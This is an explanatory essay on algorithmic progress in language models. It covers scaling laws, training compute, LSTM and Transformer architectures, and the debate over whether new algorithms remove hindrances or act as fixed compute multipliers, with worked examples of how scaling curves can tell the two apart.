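# Algorithmic progress in machine learning: removing hindrances or multiplying effective compute

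## Background: training compute, scaling laws and the architectures compared

Algorithmic progress in machine learning is the decline over time in the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) count one algorithm as twice as good as another if it reaches the same result with half the computation. From more than 200 evaluations of language models, spanning 2012 to 2023, they estimated that the computation needed halved roughly every eight months. There is much less agreement about whether new algorithms mainly remove faults that kept computation from improving performance or multiply what any amount of computation achieves. Most of the evidence comes from language models, so this section uses their vocabulary.

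### Training, parameters, tokens and loss

A language model is a mathematical function that takes text and returns a probability for every possible next token. A token is a common word or a fragment of a rarer one. The dataset that Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) assembled from the web for *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* contains 16.2 billion words, or 22.9 billion tokens, which is about seven tokens for every five words. The function's adjustable numbers are called parameters. A small experimental model has a few million parameters, and a large model has hundreds of billions.

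Before training, the parameters are mostly random and the output is useless. Training runs the function on real text, compares its probabilities with the token that came next, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made that token more probable. A training run repeats this many thousands of times.

The loss measures a model's error. For a single token, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, and for a text, it is the average over all tokens. A model that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the size Kaplan and colleagues used, would have a loss of about 10.8. At a loss of 3.4, the correct token typically gets a probability of one in thirty, and at 2.5, about one in twelve.

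Small differences in loss have large effects because they add up over a text. Hanada (2026) points out in *Deep Learning for Physicists* that lowering the loss by ΔL per word multiplies the probability of an *n*-word text by e^(nΔL). The same holds for tokens, so a drop of 0.08 per token makes a passage of a hundred tokens about 3,000 times as probable.

### Counting the computation

Computer scientists count training compute in FLOP, floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. For the models discussed here a simple rule gives the total to a good approximation:

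C = 6ND

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Kaplan and colleagues explain where the 6 comes from. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations per parameter. Working out how to shift the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again, so four more. The rule leaves out some smaller costs, chiefly one that grows with the length of text the model takes in at once.

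For example, training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of text takes, by this rule, 6 × 10⁹ × 20 × 10⁹, or 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second would need about a day and a half. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) gives almost exactly this combination as the best use of that much compute. The paper's large model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which comes to about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly 5,000 times as much.

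Since only the product of N and D matters for the cost, the same budget can pay for a large model and little text or a small model and a lot of text. Kaplan and colleagues had advised putting most of any increase into size: with ten times the compute, a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and concluded that the two should grow in equal proportion. They then tested this by training Chinchilla on the same budget as Gopher, an earlier model four times its size. Chinchilla's loss on a standard set of Wikipedia articles was lower by about 0.08, and its score on a broad set of exam questions rose from 60.0% to 67.6%. (The Wikipedia figure deserves some caution, as the authors say themselves, because a model that has seen four times as much text is more likely to have seen the test.)

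### The scaling law

Suppose that for every budget someone finds the best split between size and text, trains the model and writes down its loss. The results fall close to a smooth curve:

L(C) = E + aC^(−α)

L(C) is the loss that a budget of C achieves, and the other three symbols are constants that researchers fit to their measurements.

E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited compute because text is not fully predictable. No amount of training reveals, for example, which name a novelist will give to the next character. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020), which introduced this form of the law for images, video and mathematical problems, interprets E as the randomness of the data itself. The remainder, aC^(−α), is the reducible loss, which better training can still remove. The constant a sets the height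 of the reducible loss curve. It equals the reducible loss the formula would give for a budget of one FLOP, but nobody trains a model with so little compute, so the value has no meaning on its own. The larger the scaling exponent α, the faster the reducible loss falls as compute grows. Doubling the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 2^(−α).

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained a series of small modern language models and obtained E = 1.9, a = 86.2 and α = 0.093. With these values, doubling the compute removes about 6% of the reducible loss, and halving the reducible loss takes about 1,700 times the compute.

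Researchers usually plot the law with both axes logarithmic, so that equal distances along an axis represent equal ratios of compute or reducible loss. The curve then becomes a straight line that falls gently, with slope −α. In this fit, the reducible loss is 2.80 at 10¹⁶ FLOP, 2.26 at 10¹⁷, 1.83 at 10¹⁸ and 1.47 at 10¹⁹. Each tenfold increase in compute lowers it by the same 19%.

Lowering the reducible loss by equal amounts, rather than equal percentages, takes a larger multiple of compute each time. Going from 2.8 to 2.3 takes about 8 times the compute, the next reduction of 0.5 takes another factor of 14, and the one after that a factor of 33. The largest models in these experiments had 29 million parameters, so anything beyond a few times 10¹⁷ FLOP extends the line past the actual runs. Because equal improvements correspond to multiples of compute, researchers discuss both compute and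 algorithmic gains in multiples. The horizontal distance between two algorithms' lines, called the compute-equivalent gain, is the factor by which the better algorithm reduces the compute needed to reach the same loss.

The general shape of the scaling law has held up over many orders of magnitude, but the fitted constants have been much less stable. Kaplan and colleagues fitted their first version without E and got an exponent of 0.050. Gundlach and colleagues got 0.093, which they compare with values of 0.092 to 0.106 from a study that used the same tokenization and slightly different text, and with 0.154 from Hoffmann and colleagues, who used different text and tokenization. Published values of E for language range from about 1.7 to 2.0.

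In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) re-examined one of Hoffmann and colleagues' three methods and found that the fitting procedure had stopped too early. The reported margins of error were also far too narrow. They would have required over 600,000 training runs, but Hoffmann's team had probably made fewer than 500. The practical lesson is to compare exponents only when the text and the tokens are the same, and to be wary of any argument that depends on the second decimal place.

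Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, notes that a scaling law may summarise what happens without giving a complete causal mechanism. The formula describes how loss falls with compute for a given algorithm, but explaining why a different algorithm might have a different a or α requires looking at how the algorithms work.

### The architectures and the optimiser

An architecture is the pattern of calculations that connects a model's input, parameters and output. Two architectures have dominated language modelling since 2012.

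The older architecture is the long short-term memory network, or LSTM. It is a recurrent network: it processes text one token at a time and carries forward a list of numbers, called the state, that holds information from earlier tokens. In a plain recurrent network, that information typically fades within about ten steps. The LSTM adds a second list, the cell state, and three trained gates with values between 0 and 1. The forget gate controls how much of the old cell state is kept, the input gate how much new information enters, and the output gate how much of the result passes to the rest of the network. Hanada writes that a well-trained LSTM can preserve information over several hundred steps, but everything still has to fit into a list of fixed length, which is one reason LSTMs fall behind on long texts.

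*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) proposed the Transformer, an architecture for translation that does away with the running state. Its central operation is attention, in which the network scores how relevant every earlier token is to the current one, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses them to average information from those tokens. A word at the start of a long passage can therefore affect the last word directly. Layers of attention alternate with small networks that work on each position separately. Because computing one position doesn't require the result of the previous one, training can process all positions of a text at once. However, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length.

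An optimiser is a rule, separate from the model, that determines how far each parameter moves at each training step. The simplest, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), uses a small random batch of text to estimate how the loss changes with each parameter. It then moves each parameter in the direction that lowers the loss, by an amount proportional to that estimate. Adam, which Vaswani and colleagues used, also keeps running averages of past estimates and adapts the step size for each parameter separately. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with a variant, AdamW, because it reached a lower loss. In their comparison, the AdamW run overtook the Adam run only about 80% of the way through training, so stopping before then would have favoured Adam.

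A mixture-of-experts model is usually a Transformer in which many parallel sub-networks, called experts, replace some of the ordinary sub-networks. A small routing component selects only a few experts for each token, so the model can have a very large number of parameters while performing relatively few operations per token. GLaM, with 1.2 trillion parameters, was an early example, and DeepSeek-V3 is a later one. For such models, the N in C = 6ND has to be the number of parameters active for each token, not the total.

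### Which kind of efficiency

AI can become cheaper in several ways, and it is easy to credit algorithms with savings that came from somewhere else. Training efficiency concerns how many operations it takes to train a model to a given level of performance. Inference efficiency concerns how many it takes to run the model afterwards, which is roughly 2N per token for a model with N parameters. Chinchilla took the same compute to train as Gopher, but it needs much less to run because it has a quarter of the parameters. Models that produce long chains of reasoning before they answer get better results by using more compute at inference. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to such models was worth about ten times the initial training compute, though the models cost substantially more to run. Their study does not cover these gains.

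A better chip performs more operations for the same money or energy, but it doesn't change the number of operations a training run requires. Moore's law, the historical trend of chip capacity doubling roughly every two years, amounts to a factor of about 32 over a decade.

Better use of existing chips is the easiest gain to confuse with algorithmic progress, since it often comes from clever software. FlashAttention, for instance, saves time and energy by reorganising how a chip moves data during the attention calculation, but it doesn't change the FLOP count. The Transformer also keeps modern chips busy because it can process all positions at once. This was a large part of its appeal in 2017, but it doesn't affect a comparison by FLOP, which measures the loss each model reaches with a given number of operations. An LSTM and a Transformer that each perform 10²⁰ operations have used the same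 training compute, even if the LSTM took far longer.

From here on, algorithmic progress means progress in training efficiency, measured in FLOP. This definition is still imprecise, because better training text also lowers the compute that a model needs. One researcher prefers the term "software progress" for that reason, writing in a personal capacity in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field.

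When a newer algorithm reaches an old result with less compute, it may have removed something that stood in the way, or it may have made the compute more effective.

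## The two accounts and who holds them

In August 2023, in *The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, whether he was underrating algorithms. Amodei had long held that better models come mainly from more compute and more data. Patel pointed out that Amodei was presumably thinking of LSTMs when he first wrote this down, and that scaling up LSTMs would not have produced Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time. Amodei answered that LSTMs had prevented the compute from being used effectively. Patel restated this as the view that algorithmic progress means "getting rid of the artificial hindrances that older architectures have" rather than increasing the power of compute. Amodei replied, "That's a little how I think about it."

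The hindrance account takes its name from this exchange. The wording is Patel's, and "a little" is a real hedge, so the reply does not amount to a finished theory. But Amodei had a fairly definite picture in mind, which he had set out years earlier in an internal document.

### The Big Blob of Compute

Amodei called the document "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He had not published it by 2023, so outsiders knew it only from his recollection. He remembered listing seven factors that matter in training, but said there could as well be five or nine. The core factors were the number of parameters, the amount of compute, the quantity of data, the quality of data, and the loss function, which has to reward the right things. He called these "the key four", although he named five. The others were symmetry, numerical conditioning, and one more that he had forgotten but thought was similar.

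An architecture respects a symmetry if it treats equivalent things the same way. A convolutional network, long the standard design for images, applies the same small detector at every position, so what it learns about a cat's ear in one corner also applies in the others. A network without this property has to relearn the ear at each position, which takes more data and compute. An LSTM has the corresponding symmetry in time, because it applies the same calculation at every step. Amodei complained that LSTMs can't attend to the whole text. He said they "close you off to the distant past", and then "the compute doesn't flow".

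Conditioning concerns how evenly the loss responds to different parameters. If a small change in one parameter changes the loss a lot and the same change in another barely affects it, no single step size suits both, and training makes almost no progress over many steps. Amodei gave this as the reason Adam works better than plain stochastic gradient descent.

Most of the core factors are quantities a developer tries to increase, but symmetry and conditioning are either right or wrong, and once they are right there is nothing more to add. Amodei grouped the Transformer with these two. This is the hindrance account in outline, which explains a better architecture as one that avoids a mistake.

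The list's date matters a little, because Amodei could have predicted the Transformer only if he wrote the list before it appeared. Otherwise he only accommodated it. In 2023 he couldn't remember which came first. In 2026 he dated the document to 2017, but also said that GPT-1, an early OpenAI language model, had just come out. OpenAI released GPT-1 in June 2018, a year after the Transformer paper, so the list can't count as a prediction.

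Earlier in the 2023 interview, Patel asked what could explain scaling if it stopped working before reaching human-level intelligence. Amodei said one possibility was an unsuitable architecture. With an LSTM, he said, "the slope would be different", although "it still might be that we get there". Taken literally, his remark is about the scaling exponent and implies that an LSTM improves less than a Transformer with each tenfold increase in compute. The harm from such a hindrance is slight in a small model and becomes large as models grow.

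Amodei traced the general idea to Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who told him around the time of its founding, "The models, they just want to learn." Amodei took this to mean that a network will normally improve if it has good data, enough room and no bad numerical conditioning, so a failure to improve is what needs explaining and is a sign that something is in the way. He had already seen this in his first job in the field, on speech recognition at the Chinese company Baidu, where adding layers, data and training time kept giving better results. Those were recurrent networks, which he later described as closed off from the past, so evidently a hindered architecture can still scale, though less well than it might.

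Jared Kaplan, who led the early work on scaling laws and co-founded Anthropic with Amodei, reasons similarly. *Lessons from Jared Kaplan*, a collection of his remarks, quotes him as saying in a June 2025 talk that if a scaling law seems to fail, his first thought is that "we've screwed up AI training in some way". He treats a departure from the smooth curve as a reason to look for a fault in the training.

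In early 2026 Amodei went through the list again with Patel, in *We are near the end of the exponential*. The first five factors were now raw compute, quantity of data, quality and breadth of data, length of training, and an objective that can keep scaling. The sixth and seventh concerned normalisation and conditioning, so that compute flows in a "laminar way", like a fluid without turbulence. Parameter count and symmetry were no longer on the list, and training time was new. He also said, more bluntly than before, that clever techniques don't matter very much.

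Later in that conversation he mentioned supposed barriers, such as understanding meaning or reasoning, that had ended up "dissolving within the big blob of compute". By his account, more scale was enough to overcome these, but the LSTM's short memory took a new architecture to fix. Only obstacles that need a new method, as the short memory did, bear on algorithmic progress.

### Effective compute and compute multipliers

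The multiplier account grew out of attempts to measure progress, and the people who use it mostly don't argue for it. Hernandez and Brown gave an early version in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They asked how much more compute it would have taken to match the abilities of 2018 models by scaling up 2012 models, with more data and some tuning but no new ideas. Between 2012 and 2018, the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold, while the compute needed to train an image classifier to the accuracy of AlexNet, a record-setting network from 2012, fell by a factor of 25. They multiplied the two numbers to estimate a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute.

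Hernandez and Brown called the estimate speculative. It takes a factor of 25 measured on small image classifiers, all trained to the same fixed accuracy, and applies it to far larger runs on other tasks, which is valid only if the factor is about the same there. They thought 25 was more likely too low than too high, partly because they had measured faster gains in translation. They also recognized that the factor becomes astronomically large and loses much of its meaning for abilities that older methods could reach only by something close to brute force. In such cases, they recommended looking at the whole scaling curve.

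Ho and colleagues turned the idea into a formula. They assumed that a model with N parameters and D training tokens, built in year Y, performs like an older model with

N_eff = N · e^(g(Y − Y₀)) parameters and D_eff = D · e^(h(Y − Y₀)) tokens,

where Y₀ is a reference year and g and h are the yearly growth rates that they estimated. Since compute is roughly 6ND, the two factors combine into one, which multiplies the compute. The factor depends on the date and on nothing else. At their central estimate, two years of progress are worth a factor of about 7. A run of 10²⁰ FLOP then does the work of 7 × 10²⁰, and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP does the work of 7 × 10²⁴.

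Ho and colleagues considered the alternative, that progress changes the scaling exponents. Versions of their model that allowed for this fitted the data nearly as well as the one they chose. Anson Ho, one of the paper's two lead authors, has since written in Epoch AI's newsletter that the formula also assumes all laboratories are equally good at any given moment, which he calls clearly false. The newsletter illustrates effective compute with a curve that shifts to the left, and Ho adds that this picture assumes the old and new lines are parallel.

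Economists have adopted the same shortcut. When Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) put numbers into their theory in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, they make a model's capability depend on the product of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, so a 1% gain in efficiency raises capability exactly as much as 1% more compute. They note that this leaves out any dependence on scale. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, similarly acknowledges that effective compute reduces all algorithmic advances to one dimension and misses differences between small and large scales. It still uses the concept, citing its usefulness and its role in leading AI companies' planning.

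Amodei is one of the people who plan this way. His *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) explained to a general audience why a Chinese company had been able to train a good model cheaply. He wrote that innovations typically "shift the curve". A twofold "compute multiplier" lets a developer solve 40% of a set of coding tasks for $5 million instead of $10 million, or 60% for $50 million instead of $100 million. Anthropic and its competitors regularly find small multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes medium ones of about 2, and occasionally a very large one of about 10. Companies then spend the savings on training better models. Because he counts in dollars, his multipliers include better hardware and better use of it, so they cover more than algorithmic progress in the sense used here. But the twofold gain is a multiplier in the strict sense, because the factor is the same for the cheap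 model and for the one that costs ten times as much.

### Whether Amodei contradicted himself

In a 2023 interview, Amodei more or less agreed that new algorithms don't increase the power of compute, and in a 2025 essay he called them compute multipliers. The two statements mostly don't conflict, because the interview concerned why an innovation works and the essay concerned how much compute it saves. Suppose a fault in an optimiser wastes half of every training run, whatever the run's size. Repairing it would remove a hindrance and also be a twofold compute multiplier.

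The two remarks differ on slope. If LSTMs have a different slope from Transformers, the Transformer's advantage can't be the same factor at every budget, as it is in the coding example. But the 2023 remark was about replacing one architecture with another, while the essay's example of an architectural improvement is a tweak to the Transformer. One can consistently believe that a rare change of architecture alters the slope while ordinary improvements only shift the line. Gundlach and colleagues later found roughly this pattern in small models.

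Amodei's statements about how much algorithms matter are harder to reconcile. He said in 2023 that another invention on the scale of the Transformer would speed up progress "probably not by that much", and he went further in his 2026 remark about cleverness. Yet in the essay he guessed that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year, which is a large gain. Perhaps he means that no particular technique matters much but the steady stream of them does. That would be a reasonable view, but he hasn't stated it explicitly.

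People who talk about obstacles mean different things by them. In a widely read forecast of AI progress, Aschenbrenner (2024) counted gains in "algorithmic efficiencies" at half an order of magnitude a year, or about threefold, and listed "unhobbling" gains separately. His example of unhobbling is turning a chatbot into an agent, which mostly changes what people can do with a model, whereas a hindrance in the sense used here wastes training compute.

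### Three claims that can come apart

The dispute mixes three claims, about causes, scale and limits, though someone can accept any one without the others.

The causal claim is that an innovation works by removing an identifiable fault, which researchers can test. If Transformers beat LSTMs because LSTMs lose information from distant text, the advantage should shrink on short passages. Restricting a Transformer to nearby text should also remove much of its lead, and giving an LSTM access to earlier text by some quite different method should close part of the gap. The multiplier account implies no competing predictions, because people can calculate effective compute without holding any view about mechanism. A stronger version, on which innovations add something the older method never had, would imply large gains even where nobody can find a fault in the older method, but it is more a logical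 possibility than a position anyone quoted here defends.

The multiplier account predicts that, at a given date, the compute-equivalent gain is the same for every budget. The hindrance account suggests that the gain varies with scale, but doesn't require it. Removing a memory limit, for example, should help more as compute grows, because a weak model is still learning which words go together and couldn't use information from ten pages back if it had it. But the imaginary optimiser that wastes half of every run is also a hindrance, and repairing it gives a twofold gain at every scale. A scale-dependent gain is therefore evidence against the simple form of the multiplier account, while a scale-invariant gain is much weaker evidence against the hindrance account.

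The third claim concerns limits. If progress consists of removing faults, then at any fixed amount of compute it must end when no faults remain, if not sooner. An exponential trend like the one in Ho and colleagues' formula has no such end point. But someone who holds the fault-removal view has no way to count the remaining faults, and so can't tell how far away the limit is. Amodei himself said in 2023 that compute is blocked in ways "where you don't understand that it's being blocked" until someone frees it, and he thought the field might still be missing an efficient way of representing something.

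These claims can also combine. If removing one hindrance makes the scaling line steeper, the gain over the old algorithm grows without limit as compute grows. At a fixed compute budget, removing that hindrance yields a one-time gain.

### Whether the dispute is only verbal

A sceptic could reply that this is all a choice of words. Whenever a new algorithm needs only 1/m of the compute, one can say the old algorithm wasted the rest. A twofold multiplier then means that half the old compute was wasted, and a tenfold multiplier means that 90% was. Ho and colleagues' estimates imply a gain of about 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023, so by the same arithmetic 99.995% of the compute in a 2012-style training run was wasted. Measurements of loss and FLOP could not refute this redescription, because it only rearranges the same numbers.

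The sceptic can point to many real innovations that fit either account. Gundlach and colleagues credit the mixture-of-experts design with a twofold gain. The design can be described as making each operation achieve more, or as removing the operations that an ordinary Transformer wastes on parameters irrelevant to the current word. Similarly, the move from Kaplan's to Hoffmann's advice on splitting a compute budget can be seen as a better use of compute or as the end of a habit of training models too large for their data.

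These descriptions are also suspicious because they come after the fact. Before the Transformer existed, hardly anyone could have said how much compute an LSTM wasted. If "waste" means only "more than the next algorithm needed", then whenever a new algorithm appears, its predecessor counts as hindered, and no result could count against the hindrance account.

This objection succeeds against the hindrance account as people usually state it. The best answer is that the accounts do differ once there is a standard for unwasted compute that doesn't depend on what came later. Sorting has one. Computer scientists have proved that any method which sorts a list of n items by comparing pairs needs on the order of n log n comparisons. Quicksort achieves this on average, while simpler methods need about n². For a thousand items the simple method makes roughly 100 times as many comparisons, and for a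 million items roughly 50,000 times as many. Here "waste" has a definite meaning: nobody will ever find a comparison method that is better still by more than a constant factor. (The example also shows a fault whose cost grows with scale.)

Nothing comparable exists for language models. Hernandez and Brown contrast deep learning with sorting and explain that the method doesn't carry over because solutions in deep learning are approximate and there is no clear measure of how difficult a problem is. Nobody knows the smallest number of operations needed to bring a model to a given loss on ordinary text, for example 2.5.

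The human brain is sometimes suggested as a substitute, and Patel raised it in both interviews, but it is too uncertain a standard for compute to decide anything. In 2023 Amodei estimated that a person encounters hundreds of millions of words by the age of 18, while models train on hundreds of billions or trillions. He regarded the gap as a puzzle. But it is a gap in data, and an algorithm could use data inefficiently and compute efficiently, or the reverse. The comparison also leaves out whatever evolution built into the brain, as Amodei pointed out in 2026 when he placed model training somewhere between human learning and human evolution.

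The remaining prediction, about scale, requires no theory of waste. Gundlach and colleagues replace the single multiplier with a function f(C), defined so that the new algorithm with C/f(C) of compute matches the old one with C. The simple multiplier account is right about an innovation if f is constant and wrong if f rises with C. One can still call a rising f(C) a multiplier, but a forecaster who treats it as a fixed number will get the wrong answer for larger budgets.

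Even a clear result on how a gain changes with scale would not establish its cause. A gain that grows with compute might come from something new that large models can use, and a constant gain might come from repairing a fault that was equally harmful at every scale. Identifying the cause requires evidence about the fault itself, separate from measurements of the gain.

Better training text complicates matters further. Patel and a co-author, Han, have since argued that most progress in the main stage of training comes from data. Amodei lists data quality among the core ingredients, so in his account better text is an addition and doesn't remove a hindrance in the architecture or optimiser. Epoch AI counts it as part of the efficiency gain in its newsletter. If much of the measured progress does come from text, Amodei's remarks about LSTMs and optimisers were never meant to explain that part.

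## How a scaling curve can tell the two accounts apart

Two fitted scaling curves are enough to calculate the gain function f(C), which shows whether an innovation acts as a fixed multiplier. If f(C) is 10 at a budget of 10²⁰ FLOP, the new algorithm needs 10¹⁹ FLOP to match the old one's performance at 10²⁰ FLOP.

Suppose both algorithms follow the scaling law given earlier. They share the irreducible loss E, which depends on the text, but the other two constants may differ. The old algorithm's loss is E + aC^(−α) and the new one's is E + a′C^(−α′). Setting the new loss at C/f equal to the old loss at C cancels E:

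a′(C/f)^(−α′) = aC^(−α)

Solving for f gives:

f(C) = (a/a′)^(1/α′) · C^(1 − α/α′)

If the exponents are equal, the power of C is zero, so the gain is the same at every budget. This constant gain can still be substantial. With the exponent of 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues fitted for modern Transformers, an algorithm that lowers the reducible loss by 10% at every budget has a gain of about 3.1.

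If the new exponent is larger, the gain grows in proportion to C^(1 − α/α′). Two lines with different slopes must cross somewhere, and it is easier to work from the crossing point C₀, where the gain is 1:

f(C) = (C/C₀)^(1 − α/α′)

If the old exponent is 0.08, the new exponent is 0.10 and the curves cross at 10¹⁴ FLOP, the power is 1 − 0.08/0.10, or 0.2. A budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP is 100,000 times the crossing point, so the gain is 100,000^0.2, or 10. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the gain is 100. Below the crossing, the new algorithm is worse, and it needs 2.5 times as much compute to match the old one run with 10¹² FLOP.

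How much an innovation helps can depend on the amount of compute. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, compare this to ordinary programs, where a method whose running time grows in proportion to N can be slower than one whose running time grows with N² until N is large enough. They cite an experiment by Andrej Karpathy, who shrank a Transformer for images to the compute of a convolutional network from 1989 and got poor results. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, found that the advances they classed as compute-dependent did nothing for a small model or made it slightly worse. A single test at a small compute budget is therefore a poor guide to how much an innovation will help as compute grows.

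### Four ways the curves can differ

If the lines are **parallel**, f is constant, and the simple multiplier account is right about the innovation. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* (2020) compared compute in different years to dollars that need adjusting for inflation. The analogy fits this case exactly, because an inflation adjustment uses the same factor for ten dollars as for ten million. Hestness, Narang and colleagues reported in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) that better architectures and optimisers lowered a model's error curve without changing its steepness. This is early evidence for parallel lines, but it bears only indirectly on compute because they plotted error against the quantity of training data.

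Parallel lines rule out only a fault that wastes a different share of compute at different scales. They are still compatible with the hindrance account, because a fault can waste the same share of compute in every run, as with the imaginary optimiser above.

**A steeper line.** If the new exponent is larger, the gain varies with scale, so no single number describes it and the simple multiplier account is wrong. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, gives the example of an algorithm that multiplies effective compute by 2 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and by 1,000 at 10²⁵. Raising the exponent from 0.073 to 0.10 would be enough to produce this difference. A steeper line fits the hindrance account if the fault being removed does more harm in larger models.

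The new line can also be shallower, so the gain shrinks as compute grows. Forethought cites a claim that filtering the training text behaves this way. Neither account predicts a shallower line. Perhaps such an innovation lets the model learn with less compute something it would have learned anyway with more.

The gain also doesn't have to follow a power law. Gundlach and colleagues derived f for the switch from Kaplan's advice on splitting a compute budget to Hoffmann's, assuming Hoffmann's fitted formula is correct. Their expression gives a gain of about 2.6 at 10¹⁶ FLOP, 1.1 at 10¹⁸, 3.4 at 10²² and almost 18 at 10²⁴. Kaplan's advice wasted little compute around 10¹⁸ FLOP but much more far above it, so a researcher who tested it only around 10¹⁸ FLOP would have found nothing wrong.

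**A higher floor.** The old algorithm may level off above E, however much compute it gets. A network that could see only the previous ten tokens would do this, because some words are predictable only from earlier text. Suppose the floor is 0.5 above E, and the old algorithm otherwise improves at the same rate as the new one:

old: E + 0.5 + 3.5(C/10¹⁴)^(−0.10)

new: E + 4(C/10¹⁴)^(−0.10)

The old algorithm needs about 40 times as much compute to match the new one at 10¹⁹ FLOP, and about 1.5 million times as much at 10²² FLOP. At roughly 10²³ FLOP the new algorithm reaches the old one's floor, and beyond that no finite amount of compute lets the old one match it. This strongly favours the hindrance account, since a floor is close to the definition of a hindrance as something that stops added compute from helping.

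In small experiments, a floor is easy to mistake for a shallow slope. Between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ FLOP, the old algorithm in this example stays within about half a percent of a straight line with an exponent of 0.078. Extending that line to 10²⁴ FLOP gives a loss 0.65 above E, but the actual loss is 0.85 above E.

The nearest real example comes from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts problems and an algorithm makes successful attempts more probable. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, described the share of problems solved, R, with this curve:

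R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling the method approaches with unlimited compute, C_mid is the compute needed for half of the total improvement, and B sets the steepness. The formula separates a method's ceiling from its efficiency.

One fault they examined was a numerical mismatch. The software that generated the attempts and the software that trained on them calculated slightly different probabilities for the same tokens, and the training rule is very sensitive to such differences. Using higher-precision arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. On these curves, no amount of compute would bring the method without this fix to 0.55. Many other adjustments, such as changing the order of the problems, mainly affected efficiency.

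The example has weaknesses. Each curve holds for a fixed model, and Khatri and colleagues found that a larger model had a higher ceiling, so a developer might get past 0.52 by spending the compute on a larger model. The ceiling is also an extrapolation. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that the plateau typically appears at far more compute than most such training runs use. Within the measured range, a law with no ceiling, in which every doubling of compute adds the same amount to the pass rate, also fits very well. When Khatri and colleagues extended their own preferred recipe to 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single chip), it followed the predicted curve closely. That supports the fit for a stable recipe, but not for every faulty one.

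The old algorithm may have a size limit beyond which it fails to train at all, so its scaling curve ends there. I know of no clean example in language modelling, but several results come close.

Hernandez and Brown could not get the image classifier ShuffleNet to learn without batch normalisation, a step that rescales the signals inside a network during training. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up a Transformer trained with plain SGD on batches of more than 128 examples. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, training with some design choices became unstable beyond about 4,000 GPU-hours. A small-scale comparison can't detect a fault that appears only at larger scale, because the old algorithm may do just as well as the new one until it fails.

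If a method limits model size, a developer could still lower the loss by training the largest workable model on more text, but only down to a certain level. In the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, a model with N parameters has an excess loss of at least 406.4/N^0.34, however much text it is trained on. For a method limited to a billion parameters, that minimum is about 0.35.

A real size limit would favour the hindrance account, but an apparent one may only mean that nobody has found the right settings. Hernandez and Brown suspected that careful initialisation would have fixed the problem for ShuffleNet. Gundlach and colleagues cite work in which suitable settings left only a very small gap between SGD and Adam for training Transformers, although researchers had long thought SGD inherently inferior.

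### Two directions of measurement

The function f(C) answers the question of how much less compute the new algorithm needs to match the old one. One can also ask how much more compute the old algorithm needs to match the new one. If both follow power laws, the answer for a new algorithm with budget C is:

(C/C₀)^(α′/α − 1)

With exponents of 0.08 and 0.10, the power is 0.25 instead of 0.2. The table continues the worked example, assuming that both algorithms have a reducible loss of 4 where their curves cross.

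| Budget (FLOP) | Reducible loss, old algorithm | Reducible loss, new algorithm | How many times less the new one needs to match the old one at this budget | How many times more the old one needs to match the new one at this budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 4.00 | 4.00 | 1 | 1 |
| 10¹⁹ | 1.59 | 1.26 | 10 | 18 |
| 10²⁴ | 0.63 | 0.40 | 100 | 316 |

At 10²⁴ FLOP the gain is 100 or 316, depending on which algorithm uses that compute. The old algorithm with 10²⁴ FLOP matches the new one with 10²², a gain of 100. The new algorithm with 10²⁴ FLOP matches the old one with about 3.2 × 10²⁶, a gain of 316. The two figures would agree if the lines were parallel, as the simple multiplier account assumes, so someone who accepts that account has no reason to say which figure they mean.

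Anson Ho (2024), in *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress*, pointed out that people often conflate the two questions. He asked whether the extra compute that 2020 algorithms need to match 2024 algorithms is larger than the compute that 2024 algorithms save when matching 2020 algorithms, but left the question open for lack of experiments. The algebra implies that if the newer algorithm has the steeper line, the extra compute is larger than the saving at any budget above the point where the lines cross.

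Papers define "compute-equivalent gain" differently. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) define it from the new algorithm's budget, so they would report 316. Gundlach and colleagues define it from the old algorithm's budget and would report 100.

Hernandez and Brown's factor of 25 measures how much compute the newer models save, but their definition of effective compute scales up the old models. If newer methods have steeper lines, 25 underestimates how far the old models would have to be scaled up, as Hernandez and Brown suspected.

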